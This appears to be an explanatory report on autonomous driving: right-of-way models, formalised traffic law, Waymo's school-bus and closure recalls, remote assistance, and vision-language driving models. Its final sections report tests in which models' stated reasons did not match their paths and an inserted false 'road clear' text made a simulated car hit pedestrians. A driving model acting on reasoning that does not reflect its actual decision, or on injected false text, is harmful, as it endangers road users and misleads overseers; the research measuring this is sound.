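Time-to-collision (TTC) can give a very different answer at the same junction. Suppose the self-driving car has priority and is 3 seconds from the crossing point when a car waiting at the stop line on the side road pulls out, accelerating at 2 m/s². The self-driving car's path begins 5 metres beyond the line. After half a second, the other car is moving at 1 m/s. At that speed it would need nearly 5 more seconds to reach that path, so TTC predicts no collision. But the car is still accelerating, so it will get there in less than 2 seconds and be in the way. Comparing intention with expectation can reveal the danger earlier, because a driver who should be waiting has started to move.

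TTC can also raise a false alarm for a driver who is braking normally for the stop line, if the two cars would collide at their present speeds. The comparison method is based on the expectation that every driver will stop at a stop sign, so it gives a high risk score to a driver who runs one on an empty road.

Lefèvre and colleagues tested the 2012 version on 320 simulated collisions at a junction with stop signs on the side road. It predicted all of them at least half a second ahead. On average, it detected drivers a second earlier if they ran the stop sign than if they stopped and then pulled out, because a driver who stops gives no sign of the mistake until the car moves. The researchers then calculated how many collisions each response could prevent.

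| Response | Driver runs the stop sign | Driver stops, then pulls out |
|---|---|---|
| Brake the offending car | 88% | 98% |
| Warn the offending driver | 53% | 54% |
| Brake the car with priority | 75% | 30% |
| Warn the driver with priority | 21% | 3% |

Only the third row shows what a self-driving car with priority could achieve by braking, because the car can't control the other driver's brakes. By this estimate, its braking could prevent less than a third of the collisions caused by drivers who stop and then pull out.

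The 2012 report gives no TTC results for the same simulations, so only argument supports the advantage over TTC. The 2013 version produced no misses or false alarms in 240 dangerous and 240 safe runs, but the safe runs kept the vehicles at least three seconds apart where their paths crossed, which makes them easy to recognise. In 90 trials with real cars in 2012, every warning came early enough for the driver to brake. However, those drivers were expecting a warning, and the drivers with priority were told to stay below 40 km/h. The cars also sent each other their positions and speeds by radio. A self-driving car would have to estimate these for most other vehicles, some of which may be hidden from its sensors.

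### Traffic law in formal logic

At a give-way junction in France, drivers must yield to vehicles on the other road and make sure there is no danger before they enter. The law does not define a safe gap in seconds, so Lefèvre and colleagues used data on typical behaviour. Their method estimates what most drivers consider acceptable, which may differ from what a court would accept.

Other researchers try to write the law itself in a form that software can check. *Mind the Gaps: Logical English, Prolog, and Multi-agent Systems for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) expresses the junction rules in the UK's Highway Code in Logical English, a restricted form of English that software can translate into the programming language Prolog. A simulated car queries the program to find out whether it may enter a junction, and the program can list the steps that led to the answer. Other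 software agents record possible violations and check whether an exception excuses them.

Rule 171 of the Highway Code requires drivers to stop behind the line at a stop sign and then "wait for a safe gap in the traffic". Software can check whether a car has stopped behind the line, but it can't check for a safe gap until someone defines one. The Code uses "must" for legal duties, and "should" and phrases such as "take extra care" for good driving. Sartor and colleagues note that people know how to handle these phrases but software may need additional rules. Their system also assumes that all sensor readings are correct, so it doesn't deal with uncertainty about, for example, which car reached a four-way stop first.

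The word "impede" causes a similar problem. Suppose a rule forbids drivers who join a main road to impede the traffic on it. A car joins at 8 metres per second, 30 metres ahead of one travelling at 14. The driver behind has to decelerate at 6²/(2 × 30) = 0.6 m/s² or more to avoid a collision, which is about the effect of lifting off the accelerator. If "impede" covers any slowing, this is a violation, and it would be nearly impossible to join a busy road legally. If it means forcing someone to brake harder than 1 m/s², the manoeuvre is legal. Software can apply either definition, but the law doesn't specify how much slowing counts as impeding.

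According to *Comfortable Priority Handling*, a driver who should have yielded generally carries the blame for a crash, unless the driver with priority braked or accelerated unreasonably. "Unreasonably" is hard to define because it depends on the whole situation. A hard stop may be reasonable for a child near the road but not for a paper bag. To formalise the rule, engineers would have to list acceptable reasons for braking in advance.

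Sometimes the rule is clear but most people would break it. If a delivery van blocks the lane beside a solid double line, a car that strictly obeys the rule could wait a long time. The Wall Street Journal reports that Waymo's cars now cross the line to get past a stopped delivery truck. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked 18 experts about a similar case, in which a self-driving car is behind a slow cyclist on a road with double yellow lines. The experts consistently put safety first and were more flexible about the traffic rules. Twelve were academics and six worked in industry, so their answers are evidence of what specialists would accept, but not of what the public or the courts would.

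### Right of way is given, not taken

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, tried to replace "reasonable care" with numbers. The three worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
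- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

For a car following another, RSS defines the smallest safe gap as

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B),

where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the follower and leader. The follower is assumed to accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ and then brake at b or harder, while the leader brakes no harder than B. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

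At a junction, RSS checks whether the car without priority could still stop in time. Suppose a car on the side road is travelling at 8 metres per second, with a response time ρ of 1 second, acceleration a of 2 m/s² during that time, and braking b of 4 m/s² afterwards. It could cover 8 + 1 + 10²/8 = 21.5 metres before stopping. If it is further than that from the main road, a car on the main road can drive normally. If the side-road car gets closer without slowing and the two could collide, its driver must brake.

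A car on the main road can't simply keep going if a driver who should give way does not brake. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a green light gives a car priority, but it must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if it has room to stop. The same applies when a pedestrian crosses on red. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS.

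A car can therefore satisfy RSS and still hit someone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this, because no car can rule out every crash that others might cause. They claim only that a car following RSS will never cause a crash, and that there would be no crashes if everyone followed it. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) also states that the safety proof assumes other vehicles behave responsibly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that if a pedestrian is waiting at a red signal, the car can pass at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian". Many careful drivers would be more cautious, and might well slow down if the pedestrian were a small child.

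Templeton argues in *How's how robocars might drive in the most chaotic of cities* that if people know a car will always yield when someone takes its right of way, they will cut it off whenever it suits them. This could make journeys slow and unpleasant, and sudden stops are also risky.

A partial reply is that RSS limits what a car may do only in dangerous situations, and the car can drive as assertively as it likes within those limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to avoid overly defensive driving, which they thought would confuse people and block traffic. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, express this as a sixth rule, that a car changing lanes need not wait forever for a perfect gap. This helps a self-driving car join traffic, but other drivers still have an incentive to cut it off. A car that gave up the principle to deter them would have to risk hitting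 them.

The results also depend heavily on the parameter values. At 30 metres per second, with a response time of half a second, a = 2 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the safe following gap is 79 metres if the follower's guaranteed braking is only 4 m/s², but 19 metres if it is 8 m/s². *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) concludes that allowing for worst-case variation can greatly restrict what a car may do, and that in some situations RSS can't guarantee safety at all. Weast worked for Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that regulators choose the values, which would make the trade-off public but no easier to settle.

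For right of way, the most important limit of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is that it needs route priority as an input. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) presents a method for proving that a car's behaviour at junctions is safe, and an algorithm that calculates the assumptions each proof needs. But a proof can't establish which car reached a four-way stop first. If two cars each infer that the other has priority, both will wait without breaking a rule.

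### When a person overrides the rules

A police officer's hand signals override the usual right-of-way rules. Officers may wave traffic through a red light, stop it on green or send it down the wrong side of the road. To obey, a car has to detect the person, decide whether they have the authority to direct traffic, interpret the gesture and work out which vehicle it is meant for. The software must then set aside a rule it normally treats as fixed. If it accepts gestures on too little evidence, anyone in a bright vest can redirect the car, but if it requires too much, the car may drive into an emergency scene.

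*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reviews public reports of such failures. In 2022, police in San Francisco stopped a driverless car that had no headlights on at night. When the officer walked away, the car moved forward briefly, then stopped again with its hazard lights on. It may have been moving to a safer place to stop, but an officer could easily think it was driving off. At a hearing in 2024, Californian officials and others described driverless cars that had driven through emergency scenes and into downed wires.

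Tandon and colleagues attribute many of these failures to the usual fallback, called a minimal risk condition, in which a car that can't determine what to do slows down, pulls over or stops. This makes sense after a sensor fault on a quiet road, but it can obstruct a fire engine. Emergency crews may then lose time contacting remote assistance or moving the car themselves. The review relies largely on news reports and official complaints, so it can't establish how common such failures are, and its explanations of what went wrong inside the software are educated guesses.

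In 2026, a driverless car in Austin, Texas, reportedly stopped in the road near the scene of a shooting that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. It blocked an emergency medical vehicle until first responders steered it out of the way by hand.

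## Why did robotaxis drive past stopped school buses and into closed roads?

When a school bus in the United States is picking up or dropping off children, it flashes red lights and swings a stop sign, called a stop arm, out from its side. In Texas, drivers approaching the bus must stop and remain stopped. At a stop sign on a post, a driver who has stopped may go once the way is clear. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that a driving system has to learn both meanings, and that the one for buses comes up comparatively rarely on the road.

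Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses illegally in the autumn of 2025. In *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Ekbatani (2026) reports that Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs school transport in Austin, Texas, said the cars treated a bus like an ordinary stop sign and that some did not stop at all.

One of the first known cases happened in Atlanta on September 22, 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a driverless Waymo car that approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove down its whole left side. It passed the safety bar extended from the front of the bus, children getting off, and the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 because of a single media report. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week,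 so NHTSA thought there had very likely been other cases.

### How a software update made stopped cars drive on

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers fill in for the regulator. The failure had four steps:

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. The software predicted what the bus and other road users intended to do.
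3. From this, it concluded that the car might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The car drove on to get out of the way, while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

Getting out of the way makes sense if a public bus is trying to pull out. Waymo's software already did this before the release dated August 20, 2025, but the failure appeared only with that release, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intended behaviour.

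As an invented example, suppose a car moves out of the way whenever its software estimates a probability above 50% that it is blocking a priority vehicle. For a school bus that is loading, the old prediction software estimates 20% and the new software estimates 60%, so the car now drives past the bus even though the rule hasn't changed. The new software could still be more accurate on average, because loading school buses make up a tiny share of traffic. In its report, Waymo doesn't give the actual probabilities or explain how the software used them.

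The report gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | Date of the software release |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release widely |
| September 22 | First known failure |
| September 25 to November 14 | Waymo's cars receive 12 citations that it links to the fault |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in illegal passes and find the cause |
| October 30 | Waymo decides to release a fix outside its normal schedule |
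| November 5 to 17 | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

The first known failure has the same date as the Atlanta case, but the two may be different events. Waymo reported that its own monitoring found a car that had slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) before driving on. NHTSA describes a car that stopped, and the agency learned of the incident from the media.

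After the fix, the software no longer prioritised keeping out of another vehicle's way over waiting for a school bus. The report doesn't say whether Waymo also corrected the faulty predictions. If it didn't, a car could still wrongly infer that it was in the way, but it should stay where it was. The fix works only if the software recognises that the bus's signals are active.

Waymo reported no collisions from the fault and said the sensors for detecting pedestrians worked normally throughout. Working sensors reduce the danger but don't remove it, because a child in front of a bus may be hidden from them until the last moment.

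### Violations after the fix

Most of the evidence comes from Austin because its school district, Austin ISD, put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024. On November 20, 2025, Austin ISD wrote to Waymo that the company's cars had illegally passed buses 19 times since the school year began, about 1.5 times a week. In one case, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

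At least seven of these 19 violations are not among the 12 citations in Waymo's recall report, even if all 12 came from Austin. They may have had another cause, or the district may not have issued citations for them.

Five of the 19 violations happened after November 5, when Waymo told the district that software updates were in place. Some of the cars involved may not have had the fix yet, because Waymo was still installing it until November 17. Violations after that date are stronger evidence that the fix failed, and in December Austin officials pointed to at least three, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

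The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA's defects office, Topka (2025) asked whether the company would agree and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced the recall on December 5 but declined to suspend service, saying it believed its recent fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

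In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Hafezizadeh told Ekbatani that two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the total was 24, five more than about eight weeks earlier. This was a lower rate than in the autumn, but those weeks included the winter holidays.

Human drivers pass Austin's school buses illegally a little over 7,000 times a year. Koopman estimates that Waymo's record was "perhaps 10x worse" than human drivers', but calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure. A fair comparison would need to account for how many stopped buses each group encountered. On December 3, NHTSA asked Waymo for its count in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

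The same letter included questions about the role of remote assistance and how the driving system or a remote worker decided whether a car could proceed despite a stopped school bus. Less than six weeks later, another violation occurred after a remote worker's answer.

### When remote assistance gave the wrong answer

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere sees a driverless car's sensor data and advises the car. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a car passing a school bus as students boarded in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026.

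A school bus had stopped, its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, on a street with two through-lanes in each direction. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed, but there was no crash.

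This differs from the fault in the recall. The car stopped, and the NTSB doesn't mention the car inferring that it was blocking another vehicle. It drove on after the human agent wrongly answered "No" to a factual question. In its preliminary report, the NTSB doesn't explain why the agent gave that answer, and it had not yet determined the probable cause.

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for about 3,000 robotaxis, or roughly one for every 43 cars. About half the agents are in the United States and half in the Philippines. The company says agents advise the cars but do not steer or drive them. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a specialist team in the United States can move a stopped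 car. The distinction between advising and driving made little practical difference in Austin, where the car drove on after a one-word answer.

A driving system could treat an agent's answer as evidence and combine it with its own estimate, using the same rule that updates a prediction of another driver's intent. Suppose agents answer this question correctly 98% of the time, whether or not the signals are active. The table shows how a "No" should change the car's estimate.

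| Car's probability that the signals are active | Probability after the agent answers "No" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 16% |
| 99% | 67% |

If the car was already 99% sure that the bus was loading, the agent is more likely to be wrong than the car. Even at a 16% chance that the bus is loading, waiting is better if passing a loading bus is more than about five times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, and most people would put the ratio far higher. A car that simply follows the agent's answer ignores its own evidence. The NTSB's preliminary report doesn't give the car's estimate or explain how the software used the answer.

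The 98% may also be too high. Cars ask for help mainly when a scene is unclear, so agents get a harder mix of cases than they would if they checked every bus. A second agent would help less than calculated, because both would be looking at the same images. The car could also keep checking while it waits. In Austin, the stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so the agent's answer was still wrong and the car could have checked it again.

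Other companies use remote workers too. Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned seven operators and found large differences in the workers' qualifications and response times.

### The 2026 recall query

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, replacing the investigation that began with the Atlanta case. The agency will assess whether the 2025 fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. A recall query is a request for evidence, so opening one doesn't mean NHTSA has found the fix inadequate.

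NHTSA wrote in its opening document that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, but it kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post summarising the document, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

This shows that the fix did not end the violations, but it may still have reduced them. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks between the release's wide deployment and the completion of the fix, then 30 in the next 30 school weeks. Most incidents would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than half. Without the total number of incidents, their dates and the number of buses the cars met, nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can calculate the change.

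Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. It also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and welcomed more discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

Waymo's reply and NHTSA's finding can both be true if most of the later incidents happened between November and March. Eight months without a citation is encouraging, particularly in Austin, where every bus has cameras. But schools close for much of the summer, and a car gets a citation only if someone records the violation and acts on it. Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depended on people happening to see a car pass a bus.

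### Closed freeways

Two other recalls in 2026 involved roads that Waymo's cars should not have entered. The first concerned freeway construction zones. Parks writes in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* that Waymo had begun carrying passengers on freeways only in November 2025.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles and describes how one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and entered construction zones. Waymo attributes this to a failure to recognise the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes that included "improved awareness" of closures.

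These closures were planned, so a car that checked an accurate, up-to-date list of them would not have had to rely on recognising a sign.

On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed freeway lanes by driving between the cones that marked the closure. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The report doesn't identify those hazards or give the number of cars each reason applies to.

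If cones stand 10 metres apart, a car 2 metres wide fits easily between them. Lidar may measure every cone and gap correctly, but the row as a whole means that the lane is closed. Software that treats each cone as a separate obstacle will find a clear path into the closed lane. A robotaxi could enter a closed road this way, though Waymo hasn't said that this is what happened in the Bay Area.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19 and resumed it on June 25, after it began installing new software. The update improves recognition of construction zones and gives them more weight relative to other hazards. It also slows the car when the software detects that the car may be in a construction zone, so the car can respond before the zone is confirmed. Waymo also made changes to identify planned closures better and to let remote assistance do more if a car enters one.

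### A flooded road

The other recall covered 3,791 vehicles whose software might slow down, but not stop, for potentially impassable water on faster roads. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, but the water was impassable.

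A car that enters deep water slowly can still lose control or get stuck. Slowing helps only if the car uses the extra time to judge the water and can still stop before reaching it.

A puddle and a deep flood can have similar surfaces, so a car has to infer depth from other evidence, such as a map of the road's height or how far the water comes up a parked car's wheels. Stopping for every wet patch on a fast road would risk a crash from behind. In its report, Waymo doesn't explain why it designed its software to slow the car rather than stop it.

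Waymo's first remedy did not change that inference. On the day of the event, the company used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall on May 6. Restricting where cars drive is quick and can work well, but it depends on predicting where problems will occur.

### Four different faults

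These cases had different causes and need different remedies, even though in each one a car drove where it should have waited or turned back.

| Fault | Clearest example | What a remedy could change |
|---|---|---|
| The software misses the cue | Ramp closure signs in Phoenix | Sign recognition, or a second source such as a list of planned closures |
| The software detects the cue but misreads the situation | Cars that stopped for a school bus, then concluded they were in the way | The prediction, or the priority it gets over other rules |
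| The software recognises the danger but responds too weakly | The flooded road | The rule for when to stop |
| A human check gives the wrong answer | Austin on January 12, 2026 | The agents' training, or how much weight the car gives an answer |

Some cases may involve more than one fault. The Austin car had to send a query about whether the bus's signals were active, which suggests that its software could not determine this with confidence, although the bus's own cameras recorded the signals clearly. The Bay Area cars may have missed the construction zone, or detected it and given it too little weight.

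A fix for one fault may not help with another. Better cameras would not have stopped the car at the flooded road, because it had already detected the water. The November 2025 fix made the car prioritize waiting for a school bus over keeping out of the way, but that doesn't help if an agent tells the car that the bus's signals are off.

Tests have the same limitation. A test with seven buses in a parking lot can show whether a car recognises the lights and stop arms of different models. It is much less likely to reproduce the moving traffic in which a car might infer that it is blocking someone. It also reveals little about remote assistance unless the agents answering the car's queries don't know it is a test.

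## Can models that combine vision and language recognise situations that fixed rules miss?

Engineers can write a rule for a school bus picking up children, but not for every unusual scene a car might encounter. Some developers therefore use vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text. Given an image of a row of cones across a lane, such a model might generate the text "the lane is closed", even if nobody wrote a rule connecting cones to closures.

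### From images to words and actions

A vision-language model turns each camera image into tokens, the units that a language model processes. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA that turns an image of 448 by 280 pixels into 160 tokens, one for each square of 28 by 28 pixels. The model processes these tokens together with a question or instruction, then generates its answer one token at a time. The answer may be a description of the scene or an assessment of whether the car can safely continue. A vision-language-action model also outputs a path for the car.

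These models learn from very large collections of images and text before they learn to drive. Yu and colleagues give the example of a ball rolling into the street. A model with enough general knowledge can infer that a child may follow, and can slow the car before any child appears. An engineer could write a rule for balls, but would then need one for a dog trailing a lead and another for a runaway pushchair. Each new rule also brings exceptions, and Yu and colleagues argue that this makes rule-based systems hard to extend to open streets. For the same reason, the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes these models as particularly promising for rare and ambiguous scenes.

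### How LSRE turns a slow judgement into a fast one

Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LSRE*, use a vision-language model only during training. The car itself runs a much smaller network that has learned to copy the larger model's judgements. LSRE stands for Latent Semantic Rule Encoding, and it works as follows:

1. The vision-language model judges every tenth video frame, or one per second. It receives four camera images, data on the car's motion, its own previous judgement and a fixed prompt, and it estimates whether the scene breaks a rule such as stopping for school buses. The nine frames that follow get the same label.
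2. A second network, called a world model, learns to compress the camera images into a short list of numbers, the latent state. It also learns to predict how this state will change as the car moves.
3. A small classifier learns to give each latent state a score, g, which is positive for safe states and negative for violations.
4. On the road, the world model predicts the next 50 states, which cover five seconds, and the software adds up their scores. A total below zero is a warning of a violation ahead.
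5. To stop the judgement of the present moment from flickering, the software uses two thresholds. It changes to "unsafe" only when the score falls below the lower one, and back to "safe" only when the score rises above the upper one.

The total in step 4 is

V = g₀ + γg₁ + γ²g₂ + … + γ⁵⁰g₅₀,

where γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later states. Suppose the predicted scores are +1 for the next two seconds and −1 after that. If γ is 1, the total is 20 − 31 = −11, so the warning comes two seconds early. If γ is 0.9, the total is 8.8 − 1.2 = 7.6 and there is no warning yet. A lower γ makes the system less dependent on distant predictions, which are the least reliable, but it also shortens the warning.

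### How well LSRE works

Cheng and colleagues tested LSRE in CARLA, a driving simulator, on three rules: yield to an emergency vehicle coming from behind, follow the temporary layout at roadworks, and stop for a school bus. They made 100 ten-second clips for each rule. For each situation, they then made a second version with different streets, lighting and vehicles, using only 10 of its clips for training and 100 for testing.

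In the first set of scenes, LSRE classified 89.5% of frames correctly, while GPT-5 mini, a vision-language model that judged every frame directly, classified 94.1% correctly. In the less familiar scenes, LSRE scored 81.3% and GPT-5 mini scored 84.8%. Readers can also calculate LSRE's misses and false alarms from the published figures.

| Rule | Unsafe frames caught, familiar scenes | Safe frames wrongly flagged, familiar scenes | Unsafe frames caught, less familiar scenes | Safe frames wrongly flagged, less familiar scenes |
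|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency vehicle | 99% | 25% | 92% | 9% |
| Roadworks | 92% | 15% | 77% | 33% |
| School bus | 93% | 6% | 93% | 29% |

In the less familiar school bus scenes, GPT-5 mini wrongly flagged 28% of safe frames, almost as many as LSRE did, so shrinking the model was not the main problem there. A developer could use a stronger model to label the training clips, since speed doesn't matter at that stage.

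Some of these false alarms may be early warnings, because frames just before the danger count as safe. LSRE warned an average of 2.5 seconds before the danger began. GPT-5 mini's average over the three rules was 0.25 seconds, although the paper's summary line gives 0.05.

An early warning is useful only if it relies on evidence that would also be present on a real street. In the school bus clips, the danger began when the bus extended its stop sign, and LSRE's warning came 2.8 seconds earlier on average. The network may have learned that a bus in a clip nearly always stops, which is not true of buses in traffic. In one example, the score began to fall as the car started a right turn that led to a stopped bus. The cameras may already have captured the bus, or the network may have learned that this turn leads to a stopped bus.

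During 30 minutes of routine simulated driving, LSRE flagged 0.98% of frames, equivalent to about 35 seconds of false alarms per hour. Without the two thresholds, it flagged 8.3%, or about five minutes per hour.

LSRE's biggest advantage is speed. It typically took 9.4 milliseconds per judgement, compared with 2.9 seconds for GPT-5 mini, which the researchers reached over the internet. A car travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) covers 13 centimetres in the time LSRE takes and 41 metres in the time GPT-5 mini takes.

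Even the less familiar scenes involved the same three rules, and LSRE had trained on ten clips of each. Cheng and colleagues did not test a rule that was absent from training, such as obeying a police officer's hand signals. There is little reason to expect LSRE to recognise such a rule, because the car no longer has the larger model's general knowledge. Developers can add a rule by labelling new clips, which may be easier than writing code, but they still have to anticipate the situation.

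### Models that write a reason before they act

NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 runs its language model in the car. It first writes a short reason, such as slowing down because of a pedestrian at a crossing, and then calculates a path for about the next six seconds. NVIDIA trained it on 700,000 video segments, each labelled with a driving decision and its causes. Labellers could cite only causes from the two seconds before the decision, so that the model wouldn't learn to explain decisions by events that happened after them.

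NVIDIA tested the model in 75 difficult 20-second scenes that a simulator had rebuilt from real recordings. The model left the road in 11% of them, compared with 17% for a version that produced a path without stating a reason for it. It had close encounters with other road users in 3%, compared with 4%. *Alpamayo-R1* presents the drop in close encounters as a 25% reduction, but the difference is less than one scene and well within the margin of error. The other road users followed their recorded paths and couldn't react to the car.

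A much larger successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, came out in 2026 with 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). NVIDIA tested it in 913 rebuilt scenes, using a score based on the average distance in kilometres between departures from the road or close encounters. It scored 1.50 ± 0.13, and the earlier Alpamayo 1.5 Nano scored 1.37 ± 0.10. These ranges overlap, so the improvement is uncertain. Despite its specialised training, Alpamayo 2 Super scored lower than OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 on a separate test of reasoning about driving scenes (0.433 against 0.502).

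### Fitting a slow model into a fast loop

Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to make each decision, just within the 100 milliseconds that NVIDIA treats as the usual limit for real-time driving. Writing 40 tokens of reasoning takes 70 milliseconds of that. At the same rate, more careful reasoning of 200 tokens would take 350 milliseconds, and a car at 14 metres per second would travel about 5 metres in that time. NVIDIA suggests using Alpamayo 2 Super mainly during development, to train smaller models that can run in a car.

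Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a fast network that combines camera, lidar and radar data and runs alongside a slower vision-language model that helps with rare situations. According to slides from Waymo, both feed a third network that produces the driving actions.

With this arrangement the car can brake for a pedestrian without waiting for the slow model. Slow models are better suited to facts that change slowly, because their answers describe the scene as it was when they started working. An answer that the road ahead is closed will probably still be true a second later, but an answer that nobody is crossing may not be.

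### Reports of things that are not there

*Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested models on videos of unusual driving situations. The models often missed what was unusual and described road users who did not exist. They also described some collisions as near misses.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured such errors for three driving models in the CARLA simulator. In scenes with a pedestrian, 60–72% of the texts from ORION, a research model, mentioned something that was absent. For Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5, the range was 3–21%. Unfamiliar images can't explain ORION's errors, because its training data also came from CARLA.

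They may explain some of the errors by the Alpamayo models, which had trained on real recordings. On an empty suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four trials while its text described speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When the researchers replaced its text with an instruction to accelerate, it finished the route every time.

Other sensors can catch some of the details that a vision-language model makes up. If the model's text mentions an animal ahead but lidar gets no echo from that spot, the software has good reason to doubt the text. This check doesn't work for a claim that the road is closed, because a closed road can return the same echoes as an open one.

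### Does the stated reason cause the action?

A model might write that it is slowing for a pedestrian when it actually changed its path because of the car ahead. The simplest check is whether the text and action agree. ORION did best on this check in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, with 74–100% agreement depending on the scene and distance.

The researchers then replaced the text and recalculated the path. A text that ORION had produced when braking shortened the predicted three-second path by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated over and over shortened it by 0.85 metres. The text therefore affected the path, but not through its meaning. Text and action probably agreed because both depended on the same images.

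Alpamayo 1.5 showed less agreement, but the meaning of its text did affect its driving. On an empty road, a false report of a car ahead made it travel 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds. Its reasons are therefore more informative, but also more dangerous when they are wrong. The researchers also put obstacles in the simulated road and inserted a false report that the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it stopped for a stationary car every time. Without the false report, it stopped for all three obstacles.

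Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran similar tests, mostly on real recordings. They changed the meaning of a model's written reason and measured how far the path moved, minus the movement caused by a rewording that kept the meaning. By this measure, changing the meaning moved Alpamayo 1.5's path 14–19% as far as blanking the cameras did. For ORION and a model called AutoVLA, the average was about 3%, and deleting the text or replacing it with filler had a larger effect than changing its meaning.

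The two studies are compatible. Nguyen and colleagues expected their test to exaggerate the influence of Alpamayo's text, because the simulated images were unfamiliar to the model and so influenced it less than real ones would. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), which hid each kind of input in turn, also found that paths depended mainly on the images and the car's past motion.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether a car went left or right when its own, unedited reason said it would.

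| Model | Cases in which the path matched the stated side |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 187 of 202 (93%) |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 (49%) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) |

The Alpamayo models did no better than chance. This may be partly because the measure used only the side on which the path ended. A car that moves slightly left to pass a truck can still end up further right if the road bends right.

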